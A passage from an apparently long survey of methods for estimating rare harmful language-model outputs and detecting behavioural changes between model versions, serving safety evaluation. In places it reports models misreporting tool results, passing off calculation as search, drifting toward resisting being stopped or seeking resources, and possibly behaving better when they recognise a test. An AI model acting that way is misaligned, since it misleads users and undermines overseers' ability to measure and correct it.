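Jones and colleagues also used the same line to forecast what share of queries will have a rate above some threshold, such as 50%, when no test query does. They measured the probability of a key word in the harmful sentence, and their average error was 0.8 powers of ten, compared with 3.7 for the log-normal fit. They could also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each query is asked once.

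A fixed sentence is a poor stand-in for harmful behaviour, because a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller test, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered each query 100 or 500 times, and the responses that contained the key word anywhere were counted. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the highest rate would exceed 50%. However, repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, and 100 responses per query cannot reliably detect rates much below 1%.

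All these forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. A developer might come close by testing on past queries from real users, but attackers change their queries when they find something that works, and ordinary users try new things as models improve. The largest set in the tests was only 1,000 times the size of the smallest test set, so a forecast for billions of queries would extend the line far beyond anything the paper checked. The forecasts also don't include any estimate of their uncertainty.

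### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling takes responses from a variant of the model that is more prone to the behaviour and gives each one a weight to correct for this. If the original model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $p(y|x)$ and the variant gives it with probability $q(y|x)$, the per-prompt rate is

$$\theta = \sum_y p(y|x)\,b(y) = \sum_y q(y|x)\,\frac{p(y|x)}{q(y|x)}\,b(y),$$

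where $b(y)$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. An evaluator can therefore sample $k$ responses from the variant and calculate

$$\hat\theta = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,b(y_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{p(y_i|x)}{q(y_i|x)}.$$

The estimate is right on average as long as the variant can produce every harmful response that the original can.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful response to some prompt once in 10,000 attempts, and the variant does so 20% of the time. If all the harmful responses have the same weight, that weight is 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. In 500 responses from the variant, about 100 will be harmful, so the estimate is about 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate. The standard error is about 9% of that rate. Direct sampling would need about 1.25 million responses to be as precise.

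Real gains are much smaller because the weights vary between responses. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling on the five open models they had also sampled directly 10,000 times per request. With 1,000 weighted responses per request, the results generally agreed with those from the 10,000 direct ones. Across all their tests, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate a rate of around 1 in 10,000. When they tested two models with innocent but leading questions that could draw out flattery or invented facts, the method helped more with flattery, which was rarer.

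That comparison left out every request that produced no harmful responses in 10,000 direct samples, and evaluators need the method most for those requests. The lowest rates that remained are also unreliable, since one harmful response in 10,000 gives a 95% interval from 0.00025% to 0.056%. A request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 had about a 10% chance of being included, and if it was, the direct estimate was at least ten times too high. The comparison is therefore good evidence of the method's accuracy for rates down to about 1 in 1,000, and weaker evidence at 1 in 10,000. For one request, the method estimated Phi-4's rate at five in a trillion, which is too low to check by direct sampling.

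Estimates that take less compute made it possible to study how much the wording of a request matters. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around any safeguards. The estimated rates often differed by several powers of ten between wordings of the same request. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated rate was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. An evaluator who measures one wording precisely may still know little about how the model handles the topic.

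They then used the estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest rates among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the requests at random, so rewordings of the same request ended up in both parts. Predicting the rates for entirely new requests would be harder.

### What importance sampling can miss

In the example, all the harmful responses were of one kind. Suppose the original model also gives a second kind once in 10,000 attempts, so the true rate is 2 in 10,000, but the variant gives it only once in 100,000. Each response of the second kind has a weight of 10. A sample of 500 responses from the variant has a 99.5% chance of containing none of the second kind, in which case the estimate will be around 1 in 10,000, half the true rate. The other 0.5% of the time, one appears and adds 10/500, or 2%, which makes the estimate about 100 times too high.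 The average over many repetitions is still correct, but almost every individual estimate is too low.

An evaluator can detect the second problem from the effective sample size of the weighted harmful responses, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$. For 100 responses with weights of 1 it is 100, and adding one response with a weight of 10 reduces it to about 60. But the evaluator can't tell from the sample that a kind of failure is missing from it, and the standard error will look reassuringly small.

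A standard remedy is to draw some of the responses from the original model and calculate the weights for the mixture of the two models. If half come from each model, no weight can exceed 2, so one response can't dominate the estimate. The sample of 500 would still miss the second kind of failure 97% of the time.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, sampled from several distributions instead of one to estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. Their program repeatedly cut a story at a random point, regenerated the rest, and accepted or rejected the change, with a preference for harder text. They varied the strength of this preference and combined all the samples, so a story gets a huge weight only if it is rare under every distribution. They also calculated bootstrap confidence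 intervals for the combined estimates, which an evaluator needs for any comparison. A preference based on one score can still miss failures that the score doesn't capture.

Importance sampling also doesn't correct the judge's false alarms, and can make them more conspicuous. In the example, the variant gives harmless responses 80% of the time, while the original almost always does, so a typical harmless response has a weight of 1.25. Wrongly flagging one such response adds 1.25/500, or 0.25%, to the estimate, which is 25 times the true rate.

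### Splitting a failure into likelier steps

A probability of 1 in 1,000 is hard to estimate directly, but it is also the product of three probabilities of 1 in 10, each of which is easy to estimate. If every failure $F$ has to pass through the stages $F_1, F_2, \dots, F_{m-1}$, then

$$P(F) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2|F_1)\cdots P(F|F_{m-1}).$$

RareTrap, the method of Eshra and colleagues, splits the problem this way across prompts. In one test, they estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a high reasoning setting, writes at least 20,000 tokens in response to an artificial prompt. They started with 1,000 random prompts, and the longest tenth of the responses had at least 878 tokens. They kept those 100 prompts and made small random changes to them, accepting a change only if the response still had at least 878 tokens, until they had 1,000 again. The longest tenth of the new responses had at least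 1,719 tokens. The next round raised the threshold to 8,118, and in the last group about 335 of the 1,000 responses reached 20,000 tokens. The estimate is

$$0.1^3 \times 0.335 = 0.000335,$$

or about 1 in 3,000. The whole process took 3,700 responses, and the same number of random prompts would have produced only about one response that long.

If all the responses were independent, the standard error would be about 17% of this estimate, compared with 90% for direct sampling. The real error is larger because each group of 1,000 descends from 100 prompts, many of which remain similar. The method also needs a score that rises gradually towards the failure. Response length works, but a yes/no verdict doesn't show which harmless responses came closest to being harmful. A ten-point scale produces many ties, which Eshra and colleagues warn can bias the estimate.

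RareTrap needs only prompts and responses, so outside researchers can use it on commercial models. In four settings where direct sampling was feasible, its average over five runs fell within the direct estimate's 95% interval. The paper does not claim to have validated its lowest estimates. A provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the result for that model reflects the whole service as much as the model itself.

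*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the response to one fixed prompt. Suppose the model starts 100 responses, each with a weight of 0.01. After a few tokens, the program pauses and groups the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to become harmful. If 98 look harmless and two look risky, it continues 50 copies from each group. The 50 harmless-looking copies share their group's total weight of 0.98, and the 50 risky-looking copies share 0.02, so each risky-looking copy has a weight of 0.0004. If five of the risky-looking copies turn out harmful and no others do, the estimated rate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002, or 0.2%. In practice, the program regroups the responses many times before they finish.

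Every token comes from the original model, and the estimate is right on average however the program groups the responses, though poor grouping makes it less precise. The judge's score is a poor guide early in a response, when the text is too short to contain anything harmful, so Liu and colleagues first grouped responses by the model's internal state and switched to the judge's score later.

Their main test was how often a small story model continues a particular opening with something toxic. About a million direct samples put the rate at 1.24 in 100,000. That figure comes from only 13 toxic stories, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000. Liu and colleagues then ran each method 40 times with 14,336 samples per run:

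| Method | Average estimate, per 100,000 | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted Ensemble, internal state then judge's score | 1.29 | 2.00 |
| Weighted Ensemble, judge's score only | 1.86 | 4.79 |
| Angell and colleagues' importance sampling | 1.67 | 3.72 |
| Direct sampling (calculated from the rate) | 1.24 | 2.94 |

The averages are reasonably close to the direct estimate, but the standard deviation between runs is larger than the rate itself for every method, so a single run is nearly useless. The better version of Weighted Ensemble was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Importance sampling and the version of Weighted Ensemble that used only the judge's score were both less efficient than direct sampling. The gain of 10 to 20 times reported by Angell and colleagues therefore doesn't carry over to every case, though the results don't conflict, because they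 tested larger models and more common failures.

Liu and colleagues also found that Weighted Ensemble beat importance sampling on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. But two of the three rates they report in detail were 2.6% and 3.8%, which direct sampling can estimate fairly well with the 1,024 responses they used.

A further experiment shows how importance sampling can miss a kind of failure. It used another story opening, lowered the toxicity score that counted as a failure, and reused existing samples. The true rate rose to 28.9 in 100,000. Importance sampling estimated 12.1, because its samples came from a distribution aimed at the original, more toxic stories, while Weighted Ensemble estimated 28.5. Reusing importance samples is therefore risky if an evaluator might later revise the definition of harm.

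### Scoring the estimators

Researchers who compare these methods have to decide how bad each error is. An estimate of 1 in 10,000 for a true rate of 1 in a million is wrong by less than 0.01 percentage points, but it is also 100 times too high. Wu and Hilton therefore used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability $p$ to the estimate $\hat p$:

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \log\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1.$$

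An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, which is a problem because methods that search for failures often return zero. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. An evaluator facing a new problem can't make this adjustment, because the true probabilities are what they are trying to estimate.

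Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a more general loss,

$$\int_p^{\hat p} \frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt.$$

A small positive $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily the loss penalises underestimates relative to overestimates. With $\varepsilon = 0$, setting $\alpha$ to 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and setting it to 1.5 penalises an estimate ten times too low as much as one ten times too high. For any of these settings, the loss is lowest when the estimate equals the true probability.

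The choice of $\alpha$ can change which method performs better. Parulekar and Liu compared their splitting method with Wu and Hilton's recombination method, both of which work on a model's internal states. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting was better on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. Someone looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer recombination, though its overestimates may be a problem if every alarm has to be investigated.

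### Comparing two models

Two models' estimates are comparable only if they refer to the same prompts. For RareTrap and the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, this means the same distribution of prompts, and for importance sampling and Weighted Ensemble it means the same list. With RareTrap, changing only the procedure that generates the prompts changed the estimates by up to a factor of 100. For example, Nemotron Nano 9B gave extremely long responses to 54.5% of one set of artificial prompts and 0.9% of another. The gap between models also changed. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B gave extremely repetitive responses to 5.7% and 5.0% of one set, but to 0.61% and 0.09% of another, a sevenfold difference. A fixed set of artificial prompts can support a comparison between models, but it doesn't show how often real users will see the behaviour.

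Each estimate also needs an uncertainty. If two forecasts are each within a factor of ten of the truth, their ratio could be wrong by a factor of 100. Jones and colleagues showed the consequences when they used forecasts to predict which of two models would write the more dangerous query within a fixed budget. The forecasts were right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice, and in 79% of the settings where the true rates differed by more than a factor of 100.

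The simplest way to measure the uncertainty is to repeat the whole procedure several times for each model and treat each estimate as one observation. For the toxic stories, detecting a doubling of the rate with 80% power would take about 1.9 million samples per model with direct sampling, or about 880,000 (61 runs) with the better version of Weighted Ensemble if its advantage stayed the same at the higher rate. Repetition does not reveal an error that every run shares. With importance sampling, for example, each model has its own variant, and if one variant never produces a certain kind of failure, that model will look safer in every run.

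| Method | What it estimates | Access needed | Main assumption | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | Highest rates across many prompts | Token probabilities, or many responses per prompt | Future prompts resemble the test prompts, and the line continues | A few unusual prompts change the forecast; attackers adapt |
| Recombining internal states (Wu and Hilton) | Probability across prompts | Internal states | The two parts of each state are independent | Tends to overestimate |
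| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Rate for one prompt | Model weights and a variant more prone to the behaviour | The variant produces every kind of failure often enough | Misses some kinds of failure; a few huge weights dominate |
| RareTrap (Eshra and colleagues) | Probability across artificial prompts | Prompts and responses only | The score rises gradually towards the failure | Results depend on the prompt generator; tied scores cause bias |
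| Weighted Ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Rate for one prompt | Ability to continue unfinished responses, and preferably internal states | Unfinished responses contain early signs of failure | Runs differ widely, especially when the grouping is poor |

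## How are changes between model versions detected in practice?

A model can change after an evaluator has tested it. Its developer may train it further, a company hosting it may compress it to save money, or an operator may edit its system prompt. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or faulty updates changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot on X.

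An evaluator may want to know whether a service still runs the same model, whether a particular behaviour has changed, or whether the model has become worse. These questions need different tests. If a service replaced model A with model B, a good test for either of the first two questions would detect the change. Whether the service had become worse would depend on how much harm each score represents, because mildly bad responses would have become rarer while severe ones appeared.

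### Is a service still running the same model?

Many companies sell access to the same open models, and their customers can't see how each company runs them. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used a two-sample test to compare a service's responses with those from a reference copy of the model. They measured the difference with MMD, the kernel distance, without scoring the responses for harm. Their kernel counts the positions at which two responses to the same prompt have the same token. If the service runs the reference model, its responses should match the reference responses about as closely as the reference responses match one another. A kernel that counted only identical responses had less power, because long responses rarely repeat exactly.

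In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% for detecting watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern that identifies a text's source) and quantization (storing a model's weights less precisely). The simulations used 25 short Wikipedia extracts as prompts, with an average of ten responses to each. The test was much less able to tell 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It also detected further training more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts were encyclopaedia text.

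In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each one company's version of one of four Llama models. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit reference in at least half of ten repeated tests. Eleven failed, including all four from Perplexity and three from Amazon Bedrock. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

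A large distance between two versions' output distributions is only a rough guide to whether a service is worse. On coding problems, the distance explained about 39% of the variation in how much the versions' accuracy differed. Some pairs were far apart even though both versions solved fewer than 10% of the problems, because they failed in different ways.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, wanted a test that a dishonest provider would find harder to evade. Sending the same unusual prompt ten times looks suspicious, and a provider could route such prompts to the genuine model. Their test sends 100 ordinary user prompts once each, and works as follows:

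1. For each prompt, the auditor generates 100 responses from a local copy of the genuine model.
2. The auditor scores every response by how unexpected its tokens are to the genuine model, using the average logarithm of each token's rank among all the tokens that could have come next.
3. The auditor finds where the service's response falls among the 100 local ones, breaking ties at random.
4. If the service runs the genuine model, its response is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order. A Cramér–von Mises test checks whether the 100 positions are spread evenly.

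Because each response competes only with responses to the same prompt, differences between prompts don't add noise.

Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that send only some of their traffic to the altered model, and averaged each test's power over every share from 0% to 100%. A test whose power never rose above its 5% false positive rate would score 0.05. Both tests in the table used 100 responses from the service.

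| Hidden change | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit weights | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit weights | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit weights | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit weights | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit weights | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit weights | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Hidden system prompts that remove safeguards (six cases) | 0.858 to 0.895 | 0.753 to 0.816 |

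The rank-based test was better at detecting the larger changes, and neither test reliably detected 8-bit weights. On real services, both tests found that Llama 3.2 3B from Nebius and Novita differed from the local copy. Their results differed for Mistral on Hugging Face's service, which the MMD test flagged every time and the rank-based test flagged 19% of the time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each response. No user would care about this difference, but it moved every character by one position and spoiled the MMD test's position-by-position comparison. With the space restored, the MMD test flagged the service 21% of the time.

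The rank-based test needs a local copy of the genuine model, so it works only for open models. For closed models, an auditor can compare a service's current responses with its earlier ones, which requires repeated testing. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* reduces the cost to about one-thirtieth that of similar methods by using prompts for which two or more tokens are almost tied as the most likely response. Even a tiny change to the model can then noticeably alter how often each token appears.

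*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months, using the token probabilities that some services return. Monitoring on this scale allows roughly half a million comparisons, so a test at the 5% level would have raised about 27,000 false alarms. The study flagged a change only when the test statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. It found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Two providers said they could not share details, though one added that it makes changes regularly.

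None of these tests is good at detecting rare harms. If an update makes 1% of responses harmful and leaves the rest unchanged, a sample of 100 will contain about one harmful response, which would barely affect the spread of ranks.

### Betting against "no change"

An evaluator who cares about one behaviour can score it and compare the distributions of scores. A developer who keeps training a model, or a regulator who checks a certified one every week, will also want to look at results as they arrive and stop once the evidence is strong enough. Doing this with ordinary p-values raises the false positive rate. If an evaluator compares two means after each of ten equal batches of data and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the rate is about 19%.

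Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, solve this with a method called testing by betting. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the model has changed. For each new prompt, the old and new models both respond, and a judge gives their responses scores $b_t$ and $b'_t$ between 0 and 1. The bettor's wealth then becomes

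$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,\frac{1+\phi(b_t)-\phi(b'_t)}{e^{\varepsilon}},$$

where $\phi$ is the betting rule and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance, which is zero if any change matters. The rule is a small neural network whose output always stays between −1/2 and 1/2, so the wealth can't fall to zero. Its training uses only the scores from earlier prompts, since a bettor who had already seen the result could always win.

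If nothing has changed, both scores come from the same distribution, so $\phi(b_t)$ and $\phi(b'_t)$ are equal on average and no rule can make the expected wealth grow. A result called Ville's inequality then limits how lucky the bettor can get:

$$P(W_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ at any time}) \le \alpha.$$

The evaluator declares a change when the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a test at the 5% level. The false positive rate stays at or below 5% however often the evaluator checks the wealth, because the inequality bounds the probability that it ever reaches 20 if the model has not changed.

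Suppose a service has replaced model A with model B, and the rule multiplies the wealth by 1.5 whenever model B gives a severe response and model A doesn't. The wealth passes 20 at the eighth severe response (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6), after about 800 prompts on average, which is about as many as a fixed test needs. A rule that bet on model A's mildly bad responses (scores of 2), which are nine times as common as model B's severe ones, would reach 20 after about 90 prompts. A network trained to make the wealth grow would probably find that difference first, so it would raise the alarm because model B had stopped giving mildly bad responses.

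### How well the betting test works

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models by training them on harmful answers, and saved ten versions of each model during the process. They then had the models continue text fragments and scored the continuations for toxicity. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts for versions that had changed more.

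In comparisons of each original model with itself, false alarms stayed below 5%. Each comparison used only 24 runs, and even zero false alarms in that many runs would be consistent with a true rate of about 12%, so the mathematical guarantee is better evidence than the experiment. The guarantee is also better evidence than the comparison with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test repeated after every batch, in which that test raised four false alarms in 72 runs and the betting test raised one.

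The tolerance $\varepsilon$ stops the test from reacting to trivial changes. It works like a fee on every bet, so the wealth grows in the long run only if the distance between the two distributions is more than $\varepsilon$. This distance is the largest difference in average $\phi$ that any allowed rule could produce. Richter and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ by measuring a change they considered acceptable. Changing Llama 3's temperature and other sampling settings gave a distance of 0.0038. With that tolerance, the test still detected all five versions they had trained further on unrelated tasks such as translation and writing code.

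A tolerance also limits which rare harms the test can detect. Because the values of $\phi$ span a range of less than 1, the distance is always smaller than the share of responses whose scores have changed. With a tolerance of 0.01, an evaluator could not count on detecting a model that had started to give severe responses 1% of the time, no matter how severe those responses were or how many prompts the evaluator used. Richter and colleagues say that their test is not designed for highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only one phrase activates.

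A test that raises no alarm doesn't prove that the change is within the tolerance, which would take an equivalence test. In one of the paper's experiments, the tolerance was the effect of adding examples to a translation prompt for Llama 3 70B. The test found no difference between that model without examples and Aya 23 35B, a multilingual model. Aya's average translation score was clearly higher, at 0.123 compared with 0.079, but adding examples raised Llama's score to 0.121, so the tolerance was about as large as the difference the test was supposed to detect.

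### When the average moves too

Richter and colleagues also measured how much seven variants of Llama 3 8B differed from the original. One was the same model with different sampling settings, five had further training on unrelated tasks, and one had training that made it refuse less. Variants with higher average toxicity were also further from the original, by both the Wasserstein distance and the neural network's distance. The most toxic and most distant variant was one of the five trained on unrelated tasks, not the one trained to refuse less.

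An evaluator who tracked only average toxicity would therefore have found the same changes. This is evidence against assuming that averages usually miss changes between versions. Further training often makes many responses somewhat worse, which moves the average with the rest of the distribution. The evidence covers one behaviour and variants of one small model, so it doesn't show how often a tail grows while the average stays still. The paper's example of equal averages is hypothetical. It compares a bell curve with a Poisson distribution that has the same mean and standard deviation, with scores below zero counted as unsafe. About 16% of the bell curve is below zero (the paper gives 18%), compared with none of the Poisson distribution.

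The betting test lets the evaluator stop early, which is an advantage even when the average changes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses the same kind of accumulating evidence to monitor commercial services.

### Has the model become worse?

An evaluator has to define which responses are worse before deciding whether a change is for the worse. Kaplan did this for three behaviours: seeking more resources or influence than a task needs, resisting being stopped or modified, and complying with harmful requests. The measure is the share of aligned answers, meaning those that avoid the bad behaviour, so a lower share is worse.

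Kaplan trained two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. A good test should show more drift as that share increases. The main comparison is with a model trained on correct answers to the same questions, rather than the original model, because training itself has side effects. Training on correct answers alone lowered Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points.

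Each version also answered every question twice, so Kaplan could compare it with itself. On the questions about self-interest, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% intervals excluded zero for two of 40 versions, as expected by chance. With 30 questions in six wordings each, Kaplan could reliably detect a drift of about 3 points in a model that nearly always gave the aligned answer, and of 6.5 to 11 points in less consistent ones. With the 35 harmful requests, Kaplan could reliably detect only drifts of at least 11 to 23 points.

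Kaplan also calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies per model. Published rates for small open models are often this low, and some studies use only a few questions.

A preliminary run covered seven behaviours. The overall share of aligned answers fell by 2.6 points after fully harmful training, with an interval for the change of −8.2 to +2.4. An evaluator who looked only at the overall score would have found no significant change, although the interval is wide enough to include a serious decline. But the self-interest score fell by about 18 points, and acceptance of oversight fell by about 16, a borderline result. Kaplan chose these two behaviours after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate an effect, so the main study used new questions. In that study, the self-interest score fell by 12 points, still well beyond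 chance.

Here an average hid a change, but the remedy was to report a separate average for each behaviour. Kaplan's study doesn't test whether the worst responses became more extreme.

### Drift that reasoning hides

Qwen3.5-9B can reason in writing before it answers, and operators can switch this off to save time and money. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of aligned answers on self-interest, compared with training on correct advice only.

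| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama (no reasoning mode) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful advice was within 3 points of the one trained on correct advice, according to an equivalence calculation, but the same weights were 30 points worse with reasoning off. The model gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions with reasoning off and 2% with it on. Even 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off before the model had finished, reduced the drift from 21 points to 5.

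The cause is unclear. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning also moves every version closer to 100% aligned, which leaves less room for differences, but that can't account for most of a 30-point gap. When a model used up its token limit without answering, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again. This may explain part of the effect, because there are signs that the longest reasoning showed more drift.

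With reasoning on, the answers barely differed, so a more sensitive statistical test would not have solved this problem. The evaluator has to test the model in every setting that operators will use. Hardware also affects the results. Readings of the unmodified Qwen varied by up to 3 points between servers, about as much as the smallest drift that Kaplan could detect.

The tested models may also have answered differently because the questions looked like a test. Two judge models gave the questions an average rating of 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from one. Kaplan found no sign that this affected the results, but any evaluation of this kind could miss a decline if a model recognised the test and behaved better because of it.

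### Replaying real conversations

Developers can avoid most signs of a test by using real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes conversations that users had with the current model, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the new model write the next response. A grader checks these responses for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, and the share it flags is the forecast for the new model. After the release, the same grader checks real responses, so OpenAI can find out how accurate the forecast was.

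The study used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from four versions of GPT-5 between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-5.2 was asked to judge whether each transcript came from an evaluation. It labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of the real ones and at least 98.9% of those from every group of traditional tests.

The forecasts usually predicted the direction of large changes correctly. Among behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave, got seven right (54%). With only 13 cases, the 95% interval for the simulation's accuracy runs from 64% to 99.8%. The simulation was right in all five cases where the two methods gave different results, which gives a two-sided p-value of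 0.06. Three of those five concerned extremist content, where neither version had failed on any of the existing prompts, so those prompts gave no direction. Across all 27 cases, including small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the existing tests in 16.

Forecasting the rate itself was harder. The median forecast in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The table gives four of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 responses.

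| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator and presenting the result as a search. The forecast for it was 21 times too low, whereas the old rate was about three times too low.

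Over all 20 behaviours, the forecasts were no better than assuming every rate would stay at GPT-5.2's level (p = 0.66). They were closer than that assumption for eight of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the nine that changed less. Developers can't use this distinction before a release because they don't yet know which behaviours will change that much.

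Williams and colleagues preregistered forecasts for this comparison before GPT-5.4 came out. They replaced them after the release, but before looking at the outcomes, because they had made the simulation more realistic. They report p-values of 0.64 for the original forecasts and 0.20 for the revised ones, as well as the 0.66 they got after correcting one of the old rates, where a copying error had favoured the simulation.

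To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues compared a model with itself, as Kaplan did. They replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, where a perfect simulation would reproduce the real rates. The largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the simulation and the real service, such as how the tools worked, rather than from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers have since fixed what they suspected was the main cause.

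A match between the forecast and observed rates doesn't validate the grader. If the grader wrongly flags the same share of simulated and real responses, the two rates will agree even if most of the flags are false.

Real rates also change while the model stays the same. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within one version's deployment than between versions. Changes to the system prompt and other adjustments may explain part of this. An evaluator who compared the last week of one version with the first week of the next could therefore mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the new model.

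Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. These forecasts identified which of two versions would behave better 64% of the time, which is better than chance but much less useful for deciding on a release.

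### Failures too rare to appear

Williams and colleagues also predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than 0.00286% of GPT-5.4's real responses, or about one in 35,000. They chose this threshold before looking at the results. They assumed that the audit would cover about 700,000 conversations, that it would detect any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times, and that there would be at most ten new behaviours. To keep the total chance of missing a new behaviour at 5%, they allowed a 0.5% chance of missing each one. A behaviour with an expected count of 20 has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, and 20/700,000 is 0.00286%.

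The audit found no new behaviour, as predicted. Its weakest assumption is that it would detect any behaviour that appeared ten times. The evidence is one past case, in which an audit of simulated conversations would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out. That behaviour was fairly common, and a subtler one might be harder to recognise. The threshold is also high for a large service. At a billion responses a day, a behaviour just below the threshold would occur almost 29,000 times.

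Simulations before a release use fewer conversations, and OpenAI doesn't expect them to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Three of the four versions supplied only about 200,000 conversations each, so a behaviour at that rate would appear about once.

A failure that happens once in ten million conversations is too rare to detect reliably by simulating a million conversations, which would have less than a 10% chance of including even one case. An evaluator would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of including at least one case, and about 200 million to meet the audit's standard of ten. Detecting that a new version had doubled the rate, with 80% power, would take about 235 million conversations per version.

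The grader would also have to be almost perfect. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 100,000, 30 million conversations would produce about 300 false alarms and three real failures.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations that are likely to go wrong and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, which is importance sampling applied to prompts. This could reduce the number of conversations needed, but someone has to know which ones are risky. Old conversations also can't show what users will try once a model has new abilities or tools. OpenAI therefore still uses adversarial tests, in which people and other models try to provoke the worst behaviour. Those tests can show that a catastrophic failure is possible, but not how often it will happen in ordinary use.
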